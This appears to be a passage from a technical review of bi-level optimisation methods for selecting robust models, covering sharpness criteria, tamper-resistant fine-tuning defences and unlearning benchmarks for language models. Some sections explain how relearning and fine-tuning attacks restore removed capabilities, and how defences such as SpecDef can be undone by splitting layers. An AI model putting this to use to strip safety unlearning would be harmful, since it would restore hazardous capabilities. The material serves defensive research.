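The number of examples in each batch also affects which criterion SAM improves. Wen and colleagues prove that with one example per step, SAM lowers the trace instead of the largest eigenvalue. A developer who fears a deliberate attack would want to lower the largest eigenvalue, while one who expects random noise would want to lower the trace. Neither theorem covers batch sizes between one example and the full training set.

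The min-max objective and the bi-level problem can have different solutions. In the two-weight model with ρ = 0.1, the min-max solution is about (0.9975, 0.9975), where the training loss is 0.00001. The highest loss within distance ρ of that point is 0.00995, compared with 0.0107 for (1, 1). The difference is small here because a model that fits the training data almost exactly can also be very flat.

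*Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (Xie, Latorre and colleagues, 2024) presents a SAM variant, BiSAM, as a bi-level method. Its attack is meant to maximise the number of classification errors instead of the cross-entropy. As in BARPO, the lower-level variable is the attack, so BiSAM does not choose among near-optimal models.

Foret and colleagues wanted models that do better on new data, not models that resist tampering. They report, for example, that SAM cut the test error of one network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, turned the method into a defence for language models that have unlearned dangerous knowledge:

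minimise max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) + λR(θ)

Here F is the forget loss and R is the retain loss. The objective is min-max in F and adds a weighted R term to keep the model useful. Only F has to stay low after an attack, since an attacker gains nothing by ruining the rest of the model. Fan and colleagues also tried averaging F over random changes to the weights, which corresponds to the noise criterion.

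The weights updated in training must include those that the attacker will alter. Fan and colleagues suggest this as one reason why RMU is weak. RMU is an unlearning method that updates only part of three layers, while an attacker can retrain the whole model.

The choice of training algorithm can also affect robustness, even when the objective stays the same. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat rounding and relearning as two kinds of weight change. They found that unlearning with less precise optimisers, such as one that keeps only the sign of each number in its update, often led to models that were harder to disturb.

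### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues raised a well-known objection to sharpness. If a network's units output max(0, z), as in the two-layer networks above, multiplying the weights that lead into them by 10 and dividing the weights that lead out of them by 10 changes the Hessian but not the network's function. They prove that such rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue as large as we like at any minimiser with some curvature. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly in sharpness, so sharpness cannot by itself explain why some networks do better on new data.

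Several researchers have proposed measures that rescaling does not affect. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines adaptive sharpness, which measures each change relative to the size of the weight. If an attacker changes a by a fraction x and b by a fraction y, and the length of (x, y) is at most 0.1, the attacker can raise the loss by at most about 0.01 at every minimiser of the two-weight model. In experiments with image classifiers, the rank correlation with the gap between training and test loss was 0.17 for sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness.

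*Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) instead uses a distance that depends on the shape of the loss surface. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information, which measures how much changing the weights alters the model's predictions.

Another reply is to judge sharpness together with the length of the weight vector. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other. The two-weight model is an exception because the largest eigenvalue and the squared length both equal a² + b², so moving from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) lowers both.

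Even the adaptive measures may not predict performance on new data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested them on larger models, mostly transformers, and found little correlation. In several cases, sharper minimisers did better on data unlike the training data.

The objection is weaker for tampering, though. If the attacker can move the weights by a fixed distance, (10, 0.1) is more vulnerable than (1, 1), although both compute the same function. Adaptive sharpness gives every rescaled copy the same value, so it does not reflect this difference. It is the right criterion when changes are proportional to the weights, as with some rounding.

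The objection matters again when there is no limit on how far the attacker can move the weights. Anyone who has the weights can rescale them before starting the attack, so a defence that depends on their scale may take almost no effort to undo.

### Fine-tuning

An attacker who fine-tunes a model usually has limited data, time or computing power, but no fixed limit on how far the weights can move. A hundred steps of length 0.001 in the same direction cover a distance of 0.1, ten times the ρ of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used in training. Beyond ρ, a low sharpness value gives no guarantee about the loss, which may change steeply there.

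The attacker also minimises a different loss. Suppose that the attacker wants the two-weight model to output 2 instead of 1, and runs gradient descent on

A(a, b) = ½(ab − 2)²

The nearest weights with an output of 2 are just under 0.1 away from (10, 0.1) and 0.59 away from (1, 1). An attacker who can move the weights by at most 0.1 can therefore produce an output of 2 only in the sharper model, (10, 0.1).

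With no limit on distance, the result depends on the step size:

| Step size | Starting from (1, 1) | Starting from (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 130 steps to get within 0.01 of the target | 1 step |
| 0.414 | 1 step | Output jumps to about 43 |

The flat model seems far more resistant to fine-tuning at the smaller step size. But flatness also lets the attacker take larger steps without overshooting, and at a step size of 0.414 the protection disappears. Tests of a flat model's resistance should therefore include a wide range of step sizes.

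Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, make this point for models in general. They start from standard results on the speed of optimisation. For a convex loss, the best method that uses only gradients gets within τ of the lowest loss after about

d √(2β/τ)

steps, where d is the distance to the solution and β is the highest curvature of the attacker's loss. The defender could try to increase either d or β. Rosati and colleagues argue that d is hard to increase, because a pre-trained model already starts close to good solutions for many tasks. Making the loss flatter lowers β, which helps the attacker.

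Their own method, SpecDef, does the opposite of SAM by making the curvature of the loss much higher. It picks a few weight matrices and greatly increases their largest singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It then adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model still computes the same function. Large steps by the attacker now wreck the model, and steps small enough to avoid this are ineffective because of the computer's limited precision.

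Rosati and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after an earlier method had removed most of its ability to produce nude images. Fine-tuning brought nudity back in about 119 of 205 images. With SpecDef, nudity appeared in none, although the researchers also count a model ruined by fine-tuning as a success.

However, an attacker who knows about the defence can undo it. Rosati and colleagues prove that splitting each layer into k layers reduces the largest singular value to its k-th root. A value of 10,000 becomes 100 when the attacker replaces one layer with two. The number of added layers grows only in proportion to k. They also prove that this attack works against a broad class of defences that slow fine-tuning by raising curvature. Such defences can prevent accidental misuse or deter unskilled attackers, but they cannot stop a determined expert.

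### Relearning convergence delay

The attack on (10, 0.1) took a single step despite the high curvature, because the attacker wanted a change in the steep direction, where small steps achieve a lot. Curvature slows an attack when a steep direction forces small steps but the attacker needs to move in a shallow one. The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, measures this imbalance.

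*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition number to define models that are hard to fine-tune for harmful tasks but still useful for others. Its algorithm controls the condition numbers by adding terms to the pre-training objective, which makes the objective a weighted sum.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a criterion that covers the whole course of an attack. Let A now be the model's loss on the data it was meant to forget, and let θₜ be the weights after t steps of relearning. The relearning convergence delay is

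Σₜ (A(θₜ) − min A)

The formal definition integrates over unlimited time, and Tran and Woo approximate that integral with this sum over a fixed number of steps. The delay is the area between the loss curve during relearning and the lowest possible loss. It is large if the loss starts high or falls slowly.

For a convex loss and gradient descent with a step size of 1/λ₁, Tran and Woo prove that the delay is at most

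(λ₁/λ_min) × (A(θ₀) − min A)

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue at the start of the attack. The first factor is the condition number, and the second is the loss the attacker still has to remove.

Suppose the attacker's loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and starts 1 above its minimum. The limit on the delay is then 100. If the whole excess is in the shallow direction, it falls by about 2% per step, so removing 99% of it takes about 230 steps, and the delay is about 50. If all of it is in the steep direction, one step removes it, and the delay is 1. The limit is 100 in both cases, so raising the condition number makes a long delay possible but does not guarantee one.

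The bound also gives little information about overparameterised models. Cooper's count implies that most directions at their minimisers have no curvature, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the condition number is infinite. Tran and Woo avoid this by assuming, in the general version of their result, that the loss curves upward in every direction.

Another weakness is that a high starting loss can inflate the delay. In the example with the shallow direction, doubling the starting excess doubles the delay, but the attacker needs only about 34 more steps to reach the same final loss. The number of steps needed to regain a chosen level of ability would measure the attacker's effort more directly.

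Tran and Woo built an unlearning method on their analysis. Each step again uses a weighted sum, lowering the loss on the data to keep and raising the loss on the data to forget, and mixes some random noise into the weights to increase the condition number. In image classification, the method delayed relearning by gradient descent for a long time and kept accuracy close to that of a model retrained without the forgotten data.

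The result was different for Stable Diffusion, where the attacker used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size separately for each weight. Tran and Woo added their method to two existing ways of removing nudity:

| Existing method | Delay on its own | Delay with noise added | Delay with noise and raised forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 538 | 524 | 517 |
| SalUn | 530 | 525 | 507 |

The additions reduced the amount of nudity in the images before an attack, but they also made relearning slightly faster. Tran and Woo attribute this to Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight and can therefore partly compensate for the differences in curvature that were supposed to cause the delay. A developer who selects models by this criterion should therefore compute it with the optimisers that an attacker is likely to use, and at several step sizes for each.

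## How can the two-level problem be solved?

After choosing a criterion, a developer still has to search a set of models that nobody can describe directly. A common way to optimise over a set is to take a step that lowers U and then move to the nearest point in the set. Ahmadi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, point out that finding the nearest minimiser of L is essentially as hard as solving the lower-level problem. The usual methods for hyperparameter tuning do not fit either. As Grazzi and colleagues explain, they assume that the lower-level problem has a single solution, which would leave no choice of model.

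Another standard approach treats L(θ) ≤ min L as a constraint and looks for a Lagrange multiplier. Jiang, Abolfazli and colleagues (2022), in *A Conditional Gradient-based Method for Simple Bilevel Optimization with Convex Lower-level Problem*, explain why this fails. The theory requires some θ with L(θ) < min L (Slater's condition), but no model has a loss below the minimum.

A small tolerance creates only a little room. In the earlier example, where L is the squared distance from θ to the interval from −1 to 1 and U is (θ − 2)², a tolerance of ε gives a multiplier of 1/√ε − 1, which is 9 for ε = 0.01 and 999 for ε = 0.000001. Jiang and colleagues warn that such growth slows algorithms down and makes them numerically unstable.

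The developer also needs an estimate of min L, which is hard to get when L is not convex. Zero is a good estimate if the loss cannot be negative and the model can fit its data almost perfectly.

### Errors at the two levels

An algorithm that stops after a limited number of steps makes an error at each level. If U* is the lowest value of U among the exact minimisers of L, the errors are:

lower-level error = L(θ) − min L

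upper-level error = U(θ) − U*

The lower-level error is never negative, but the upper-level error can be, because the tolerance allows models whose upper-level objective is below U*. In the example, the upper-level error at θ = 1.1 is −0.19.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two standards of success in *Functionally Constrained Algorithm Solves Convex Simple Bilevel Problems*. An absolute optimal solution has an upper-level error close to zero, whether positive or negative. A weak optimal solution may have any negative upper-level error, as long as L is close to its minimum. The point θ = 1.1 meets only the weak standard.

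The weak standard compares a model only with the best exact minimiser, so θ = 1 meets it too, even though R(0.01) contains a better model.

### Changing the weight during training

Instead of solving a new weighted sum for each smaller weight, as in Tikhonov and Arsenin's technique, an algorithm can shrink the weight on U as it runs:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − h(∇L(θₖ) + σₖ∇U(θₖ))

Here h is the step size, and the weight on U is σₖ, the inverse of the λ used earlier. Jiang and colleagues credit Cabot (2005) and Solodov (2007) with methods that adjust this weight during the run and converge to the bi-level solution in convex problems.

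The weight σ must not fall too fast. Suppose a run starts at θ = −1 with h = 0.1. Every point from −1 to 1 minimises L, so only U moves the model there. If σ starts at 1 and halves at every step, the model stops near θ = 0.05, where the training loss is zero but U is 3.8, compared with 1 at θ = 1. If σₖ = 1/k, the model reaches θ = 1 after about 114 steps, goes slightly past it and then returns towards it as σ shrinks.

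Cabot's and Solodov's results guarantee eventual convergence but don't bound how long it takes. According to Jiang and colleagues, Kaushik and Yousefian (2021) were the only earlier researchers to bound the number of steps needed to reduce both errors. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to bring each error down to ε. Ignoring constants, that is 100 million steps for an error of 0.01.

*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) alternates steps of an ordinary solver with increases in the weight on the higher-priority objective. Its convergence theorem covers only stationary points of the top-priority objective, so it does not guarantee any gain in U. The paper also warns that large weights make the combined objective ill-conditioned. In the squared-distance example with λ = 99, the curvature is 2 to the left of θ = 1 and 200 to the right. Gradient descent is unstable on the right if the step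 size h exceeds 0.01, and steps that small make slow progress on the left.

### Letting the algorithm find the weight

For the relaxed problem, an algorithm can adjust the weight itself. Let c be the highest training loss that the developer will accept, min L + ε. The algorithm takes a step that lowers U + μL, then updates the multiplier μ:

μ ← max(0, μ + r(L(θ) − c))

The multiplier rises when the training loss is above the limit and falls when it is below. Jarne Ornia and colleagues adjusted the weight on a policy's return in a similar way.

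Gong, Liu and Liu (2021) object in *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization* that such methods are unsound for non-convex problems. The earlier choice between models A, B and C illustrates this. With c = 0.01, the right answer is B, but no fixed weight selects it. When μ is below 50, C has the lowest sum, but its loss exceeds the limit, so μ rises. When μ is above 50, A has the lowest sum, and μ falls. The algorithm therefore keeps switching between A and C.

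An augmented Lagrangian method can avoid this by adding a squared term. Before each update of μ, it minimises

U(θ) + [max(0, μ + r(L(θ) − c))² − μ²] / (2r)

With μ = 50 and r = 3,000, this objective is 0.65 for A and C but 0.6 for B. The method therefore picks B, and μ stays at 50 because B's loss is exactly at the limit. However, a large r brings back ill-conditioning, and nobody can guarantee finding the global minimum of this objective for a neural network.

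*Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization* (2023) adapts the augmented Lagrangian method to training neural networks. However, it constrains the size of each weight matrix, not the training loss.

### Cutting planes

The graph of a convex function never runs below any of its tangents. Jiang and colleagues use this fact to replace the unknown set of minimisers with a simpler set that contains it. Their method starts from a near-minimiser θ₀. At each later point θₖ, it keeps only the points s that satisfy

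L(θₖ) + ∇L(θₖ)·(s − θₖ) ≤ L(θ₀)

The left side is the tangent's height at s. If it exceeds L(θ₀), the true loss at s does too, so s cannot be a minimiser. The method picks the s that minimises ∇U(θₖ)·s among the remaining points in a bounded region. It then moves θₖ a fraction 2/(k + 2) of the way to s. This update is called a conditional gradient step.

In the squared-distance example, suppose the search covers −3 to 3 and starts at θ = 1. The first steps are large and take θ to 3, −1, 1 and 1.8. At 1.8 the loss is 0.64 and its slope is 1.6, so the tangent reaches zero at 1.4. This cut rules out every point above 1.4, and the method moves a third of the way to 1.4, reaching 1.67. Each later cut falls halfway between the current point and 1. After 100 steps θ is about 1.04, with an upper-level error of −0.08.

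Jiang and colleagues saw similar overshooting in a regression experiment with 730 attributes and about 640 training examples. The lower level minimised the training error, and the upper level minimised the validation error. After the initial stage, U rose towards U*.

Estimating gradients from small batches of examples introduces random error, which can tilt the cutting plane so that it excludes true minimisers. *Projection-Free Methods for Stochastic Simple Bilevel Optimization with Convex Lower-level Problem* (2023) shifts the plane outwards to allow for this error. The training loss can rise a lot if the shift is too large, and there may be no points left to choose from if it is too small.

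For neural networks, even exact gradients can give a cut that wrongly excludes a minimiser. In the two-weight model with loss ½(ab − 1)², suppose the run starts from an exact minimiser and reaches (2, 0.6). The tangent plane at that point equals 0.06 at (1, 1), which is above the starting loss of zero. The cut therefore excludes (1, 1), although it is one of the two flattest minimisers.

### Faster methods for convex problems

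Accelerated methods need fewer steps because they carry some of the previous movement forward. Samadi and colleagues apply this idea to a weighted sum with a fixed σ. For smooth objectives, their update is

xₖ = yₖ − γ(∇L(yₖ) + σ∇U(yₖ))

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ + mₖ(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

Here γ is the step size, and mₖ starts at 0 and rises towards 1. Both errors fall in proportion to 1/K² after K steps if σ is small enough and L has weak sharp minima, meaning that L rises by at least α per unit of distance from its minimisers. The largest σ allowed is α divided by twice the slope of U at the solution. In the example with the kinked loss, α and the slope are both 2, so σ can be up to 0.5. This limit corresponds to a λ of at least 2, while the weighted sum is already exact at λ = 1.

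Cao and colleagues combine acceleration with cutting planes. Their method also runs an accelerated search on L alone to get a better estimate of min L for each new cut. It then takes a step that lowers U and moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the cut.

Zhang and colleagues search for U* instead. They guess a value t and minimise the larger of U(θ) − t and L(θ) − ĉ, where ĉ is an estimate of min L. If this minimum is clearly above zero, no near-minimiser of L has a U as low as t, so they raise t. Otherwise they lower it.

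For example, suppose we know that U* lies between 0 and 1, the estimate ĉ is exact, and the method accepts a guess t if the minimum is at most 0.01. For t = 0.5 the minimum is 0.0625, so the guess is too low. For t = 0.75 it is 0.0156, so the guess is still too low. For t = 0.875 it is 0.0039, so the method accepts the guess and tries a lower value. After seven guesses it reaches θ ≈ 1.10, which is close to the best model in R(0.01).

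The table compares the number of steps needed to bring both errors down to ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. All four results assume that L and U are convex, along with various conditions on smoothness and the search region.

| Method | Steps in general | Steps with weak sharp minima |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Samadi and colleagues | 1/ε | 1/√ε |
| Cao and colleagues | 1/ε | 1/√ε |
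| Zhang and colleagues | 1/√ε | 1/√ε |

For ε = 0.0001, this is the difference between 10,000 steps and 100. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method in a broad class of gradient-based algorithms can do much better than 1/√ε.

### Why the best value of U can stay out of reach

The general rates in the table are for weak optimal solutions. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient-based algorithms cannot generally find absolute optimal solutions, even when both objectives are convex and smooth. Their theorem covers algorithms that change a weight only after some gradient has been non-zero for that weight, which includes most methods that take gradient steps. For any such algorithm and any number of steps T, they construct a problem whose solution is within distance 1 of the starting point. On this problem, U starts at least 1/48 away from U* and stays at its starting value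 for all T steps.

The proof uses functions whose gradients reveal one new weight at a time. A simple example is a chain of 100 weights, all starting at zero, with the loss

L(θ) = ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − θ₁)² + … + ½(θ₁₀₀ − θ₉₉)²

The only minimiser of L sets every weight to 1. At the start, only θ₁ has a non-zero gradient. Once θ₁ moves, θ₂ has one too, and so on along the chain. Now let U be ½θ₁₀₀², which has zero gradient until θ₁₀₀ moves. A good algorithm can reduce L from 0.5 to 0.005 in 99 steps, but θ₁₀₀ is still zero, so U is zero, while U* is 0.5. A hundredth step could fix this, but the same problem would arise with a longer chain.

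In the chain, the upper-level error is negative, so it meets the weak standard. The same must be true of Zhang and colleagues' smooth examples when T is large, because their algorithm can make any positive error small. In convex problems, a developer can therefore still find a model at least as robust as the best exact minimiser by accepting a slightly higher training loss. The theorem also doesn't rule out finding the best model in R(ε) for a fixed positive ε, since that set has an interior and ordinary constrained methods apply.

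But if the result has a lower U than expected, the developer cannot conclude that an exact minimiser with a U that low exists, because a finite number of gradient steps may not be enough to show this.

### Combining gradients in neural networks

For neural networks, researchers usually choose each step so that lowering U does not undo the progress on L. The dynamic barrier method of Gong and colleagues looks for the direction v closest to ∇U that satisfies ∇L·v ≥ φ. The number φ, called the barrier, specifies how fast L must fall. The solution is

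v = ∇U + λ∇L, where λ = max(0, (φ − ∇U·∇L) / ‖∇L‖²)

The updated parameters are then θ − hv. For the exact problem, φ can be β‖∇L‖² with β > 0. Setting β = 1 requires L to fall, to first order, at least as fast as in ordinary gradient descent.

For example, suppose ∇L = (1, 0) and ∇U = (−1, 1). Then ∇U·∇L = −1, so a small step along −∇U would lower U but raise L. With β = 1, φ is 1 and λ is (1 + 1)/1 = 2. The direction is therefore (−1, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (1, 1). The table shows the approximate effect of a step with h = 0.01 for this and other choices.

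| Choice of direction | v | Change in L | Change in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇L alone | (1, 0) | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| ∇U alone | (−1, 1) | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Barrier φ = 1 | (1, 1) | −0.01 | 0 |
| Barrier φ = 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Barrier φ = 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.01 |
| Barrier φ = −0.5 | (−0.5, 1) | +0.005 | −0.015 |

A barrier of zero removes exactly the part of ∇U that conflicts with training. A negative barrier lets the training loss rise, which is useful when the model is already inside R(ε). Gong and colleagues therefore set φ = α(L(θ) − c), where c is again the highest acceptable loss. With α = 100 and a loss 0.005 below the limit, φ is −0.5, and a step with h = 0.01 raises the loss exactly to the limit.

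Gong and colleagues proved that, with infinitely small steps, L never rises while it is above c, and U never rises once L is within the limit. The relaxed problem is also easier to solve numerically, because the multiplier λ stays bounded until the model reaches R(ε), as long as ∇L does not approach zero before then.

In the exact problem, λ can grow without limit as ∇L shrinks. If ∇L has fallen to (0.01, 0) in the example, with β = 1, then λ is 101 and v is (0.01, 1). This is still a sensible direction because the large multiplier applies to a tiny gradient. But if a small batch of examples gives (0.01, 0.1) as the estimate of ∇L, the two gradients appear to point in similar directions, so λ is zero and v is (−1, 1). The step then moves θ₁ in the direction that raises the true loss.

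*Careful with that Scalpel* (Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method called Bloop, which follows ∇L and adds a multiple of the part of ∇U perpendicular to it. The paper shows that when noise dominates the estimate of ∇L, removing the part of ∇U parallel to that estimate has almost no effect on average. In a model with p weights, it only multiplies ∇U by 1 − 1/p, so the method becomes a weighted sum of ∇L and ∇U. Bloop therefore removes the part of ∇U parallel to a moving average of recent training gradients, which is much less noisy.

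Hsieh and colleagues report that Bloop achieved better trade-offs between two losses than a weighted sum or methods that combine gradients without the average. They tested it on image and language tasks, such as training a language model to do well on both a large general dataset and a small specialised one. They did not test resistance to attacks. Reisizadeh and colleagues use a related update for unlearning.

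### Stationary does not mean most robust

Since finding the global solution is intractable for general non-convex problems, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, settle for a stationary point. This is a point at which, for some λ ≥ 0 and small numbers ε₁ and ε₂,

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ ε₁ and ‖∇U(θ) + λ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ ε₂

No small move from such a point can lower L much, and none can lower U much without raising L. With exact gradients, a version of the dynamic barrier method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach such a point when both limits are ε.

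A stationary point may be far from solving even the lower-level problem. In the two-weight model with U = a² + b², the gradients of L and U are both zero at (0, 0). This point therefore meets the conditions exactly, even though the model there outputs zero for every input.

Stationarity also doesn't show whether a distant minimiser of L has a lower U. *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a test problem in which the minimisers of L are isolated points 2π apart on a line, and U increases with the distance from a chosen point. A point very close to each minimiser meets both conditions, because a small displacement can make ∇L point directly against ∇U, and λ can be as large as necessary. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the guarantee near any of the minimisers, however high U is there. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that when L has several local minima, their method optimises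 U only relative to the one it encounters.

Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the dynamic barrier method on a problem whose minimisers form a sine curve. The method came closer to stationarity than every weighted sum they tried. However, the point that minimises U also lies on the curve, so every weighted sum has the right global solution. The experiment therefore shows that the dynamic barrier method searched better, but not that it defines the best model better.

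The guarantees weaken further when gradients come from random samples. Ahmadi and colleagues first proved a bound under a "rare-visit" assumption, which limits how often the algorithm reaches points where ∇L is small and opposes ∇U. Nobody can check this assumption in advance, and it is doubtful in the squared-distance example, where all points just to the right of the solution are like this.

Without the assumption, the best method of Ahmadi and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ sampled gradients of U and 1/ε⁸ of L. *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* reduces these numbers to 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁷ by removing one term from the formula for the multiplier. Even so, ε = 0.01 would require about 10¹⁴ sampled gradients of L, ignoring constants. These are worst-case limits and a poor guide to typical speed. In the paper's numerical test, the new method did no better than the earlier ones.

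### Computing cost and the cheapest alternative

An ordinary training step needs one gradient. Combining gradients needs two, plus memory to hold them separately, and Bloop also stores the moving average. The criterion can require many more gradients. For example, if U is the loss after a ten-step attack on the inputs, each training step needs twelve gradients, ten for the attack, one for U and one for L. The developer could reduce the computation by training normally first and combining gradients only in a short second phase. But that phase would start near the minimiser that ordinary training had led to, and the model might not move far from it.

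The simplest alternative is to train many models normally, discard those outside the tolerance, and keep the one with the lowest U. This works with any criterion the developer can measure, even if it has no useful gradient, and the models can be trained in parallel. With 59 independent runs that meet the tolerance, there is a 95% chance that at least one model is among the most robust 5% of those the training procedure produces.

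However, the gains from extra runs diminish quickly. If robustness is normally distributed across runs, the best of 50 models is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. For D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies, going from 50 runs to 1,000 would add only about two percentage points of accuracy on pixelated images.

Training many models also cannot find kinds of models that the training procedure never produces, such as the robust two-layer networks that gradient flow misses. Combining gradients changes the path training takes, and running this combined method from several starting points reduces the risk of ending at a poor local solution. The developer can then measure U for each result and keep the best.

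## What have experiments on language models found?

Most experiments that apply the bi-level formulation to language models concern unlearning. Many settings of the weights may remove the chosen knowledge and keep the rest about equally well, but a relearning attack may restore the removed knowledge much faster in some than in others.

### How researchers measure forgetting

MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning copyrighted text, starts from models trained on the Harry Potter books or on BBC News articles. It measures what remains after unlearning with two scores, each from 0 to 100. Verbatim memory is how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original. Knowledge memory is how closely its answers to questions match the correct ones. MUSE measures usefulness by knowledge memory on related material that the model should keep.

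WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten everything should get about 25% right. Researchers usually measure usefulness here by accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. In a third benchmark, TOFU, a model must forget some of 200 invented authors. The models in all the experiments below have between one and eight billion weights.

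Most unlearning methods minimise a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. The choice of forget loss affects whether a bi-level version has a solution. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, lowers the log-probability that the model gives to the unwanted text, which can fall without limit, so the lower-level problem has no minimiser. When Reisizadeh and colleagues ran gradient ascent on MUSE, it wiped out the useful knowledge along with the unwanted knowledge.

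Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is gentler. If π is the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted text and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, the NPO loss is

(2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

The constant β sets how strongly the method pushes π down. The loss starts at (2/β) log 2 and approaches zero as π does. Like cross-entropy, it never reaches zero, so only the relaxed problem has a solution.

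### Forgetting first, usefulness second

BLUR is the one method in this section that its designers derived from a true simple bi-level problem, with forgetting at the lower level and retained usefulness at the upper. Write F for the forget loss and R for the retain loss. Each BLUR step moves the weights against the direction

u = γ∇F + ∇R − (∇F·∇R / ‖∇F‖²) ∇F

The last term removes the part of ∇R that is parallel to ∇F, so to first order, only γ controls how fast the forget loss falls.

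With ∇F = (1, 0), ∇R = (−1, 1) and γ = 1, BLUR's direction is (1, 1), the same as the dynamic barrier method's. The two methods differ when the gradients don't conflict. If ∇R is (3, 1), BLUR still moves along (1, 1), while the barrier method would move along (3, 1) and lower F three times as fast and R two and a half times as fast. BLUR may lose little progress in practice, because Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the two gradients conflicted during most of an NPO run on MUSE.

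The main results are below. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference. RMU makes a model unlearn by pushing its internal activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. The MUSE experiments used LLaMA-2 7B, and the WMDP experiments used Zephyr-7B.

| Method | MUSE News: knowledge to forget / to keep | MUSE Books: knowledge to keep | WMDP biology / cybersecurity | MMLU |
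|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 / 55.2 | 66.9 | 63.7% / 44.0% | 58.1% |
| NPO | 43.9 / 37.5 | 31.8 | 42.5% / 28.3% | 40.0% |
| SimNPO | 46.2 / 35.9 | 49.3 | 41.6% / 32.2% | 47.1% |
| BLUR with the NPO loss | 29.0 / 46.7 | 52.7 | 27.6% / 26.5% | 48.4% |
| RMU | – | – | 31.2% / 28.2% | 57.1% |
| BLUR with the RMU losses | – | – | 26.9% / 26.6% | 57.0% |

The Books column comes closest to the comparison the bi-level problem requires, because NPO, SimNPO and BLUR all reduced both forgetting scores to zero there. Of the three, BLUR kept the most useful knowledge.

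The gain over RMU is harder to attribute, because some of the extra forgetting may come from a change in the loss weights instead of from the projection. RMU gives the retain loss 1,200 times the weight of the forget loss. BLUR with the same losses used γ = 0.00125, which makes the ratio only 800.

According to the abstract of the published version, BLUR consistently outperforms all the leading algorithms across tasks, models and metrics. The results in the 2025 tables are more mixed. On TOFU, SimNPO preserved more of the model's usefulness than BLUR did (0.57 against 0.52 when forgetting 5% of the data). On MUSE News, the privacy leakage score should be close to zero, but it was 109.5 for BLUR and 109.4 for NPO. A model retrained without the articles still scores 33.1 on the knowledge to be forgotten, because some answers are easy to guess. BLUR scored 29.0, so it left the model doing worse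 than one that had never seen the articles.

Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test the finished models against attacks. Neither level of BLUR's optimization problem takes into account what happens to a model after training, so BLUR selects for usefulness, and any durability is incidental.

A mild test by other researchers suggests that the forgetting can be shallow. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) used BLUR to train Llama-3.2-1B to forget 1% of the TOFU data. As judged by another language model, the trained model still answered 36% of the questions about that data correctly. When the questions were reworded, it answered 49% correctly and the original model answered 50%, so rewording removed almost all of the difference between them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BLUR, because Choi and colleagues tuned the other methods for this task but used BLUR's published settings, which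 came from experiments with 5% and 10% of the data.

### Stopping when the model has forgotten enough

SAUL replaces the lower-level minimisation with a threshold. Let P(θ) be the model's ordinary prediction loss on the data to forget, which rises as the model forgets. The problem is

minimise R(θ) subject to P(θ) ≥ α

This constrained problem avoids the difficulty with gradient ascent because the developer doesn't have to find a maximum that does not exist. In the main TOFU experiment, α was 10, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.00005 for the correct token if the loss is averaged over tokens.

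A multiplier controls how strongly training pushes the model to forget, as in the augmented Lagrangian method. Once P stays above α, the multiplier falls to zero and training continues on the retain loss alone.

SAUL also builds robustness into the constraint. It replaces P(θ) with the lowest value of P within a small distance of θ, so the model must still have forgotten after the small weight change that lowers P the most. For the retain loss, it minimises the highest value near θ. SAUL therefore requires forgetting to be robust, and chooses among the models that meet this requirement by how useful they are.

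On the 1% TOFU task, Choi and colleagues combined accuracy on the remaining authors, on real authors and on world facts into one usefulness score. SAUL scored 72.8, compared with 57.3 without its rule for when to stop forgetting, 66.0 without its flatness requirement and 61.2 without either. The flatness requirement therefore raised the score only when the stopping rule was also used, and otherwise lowered it. However, the version without the flatness requirement also used a threshold of 30 instead of 10, so its lower score may not be due only to removing that requirement.

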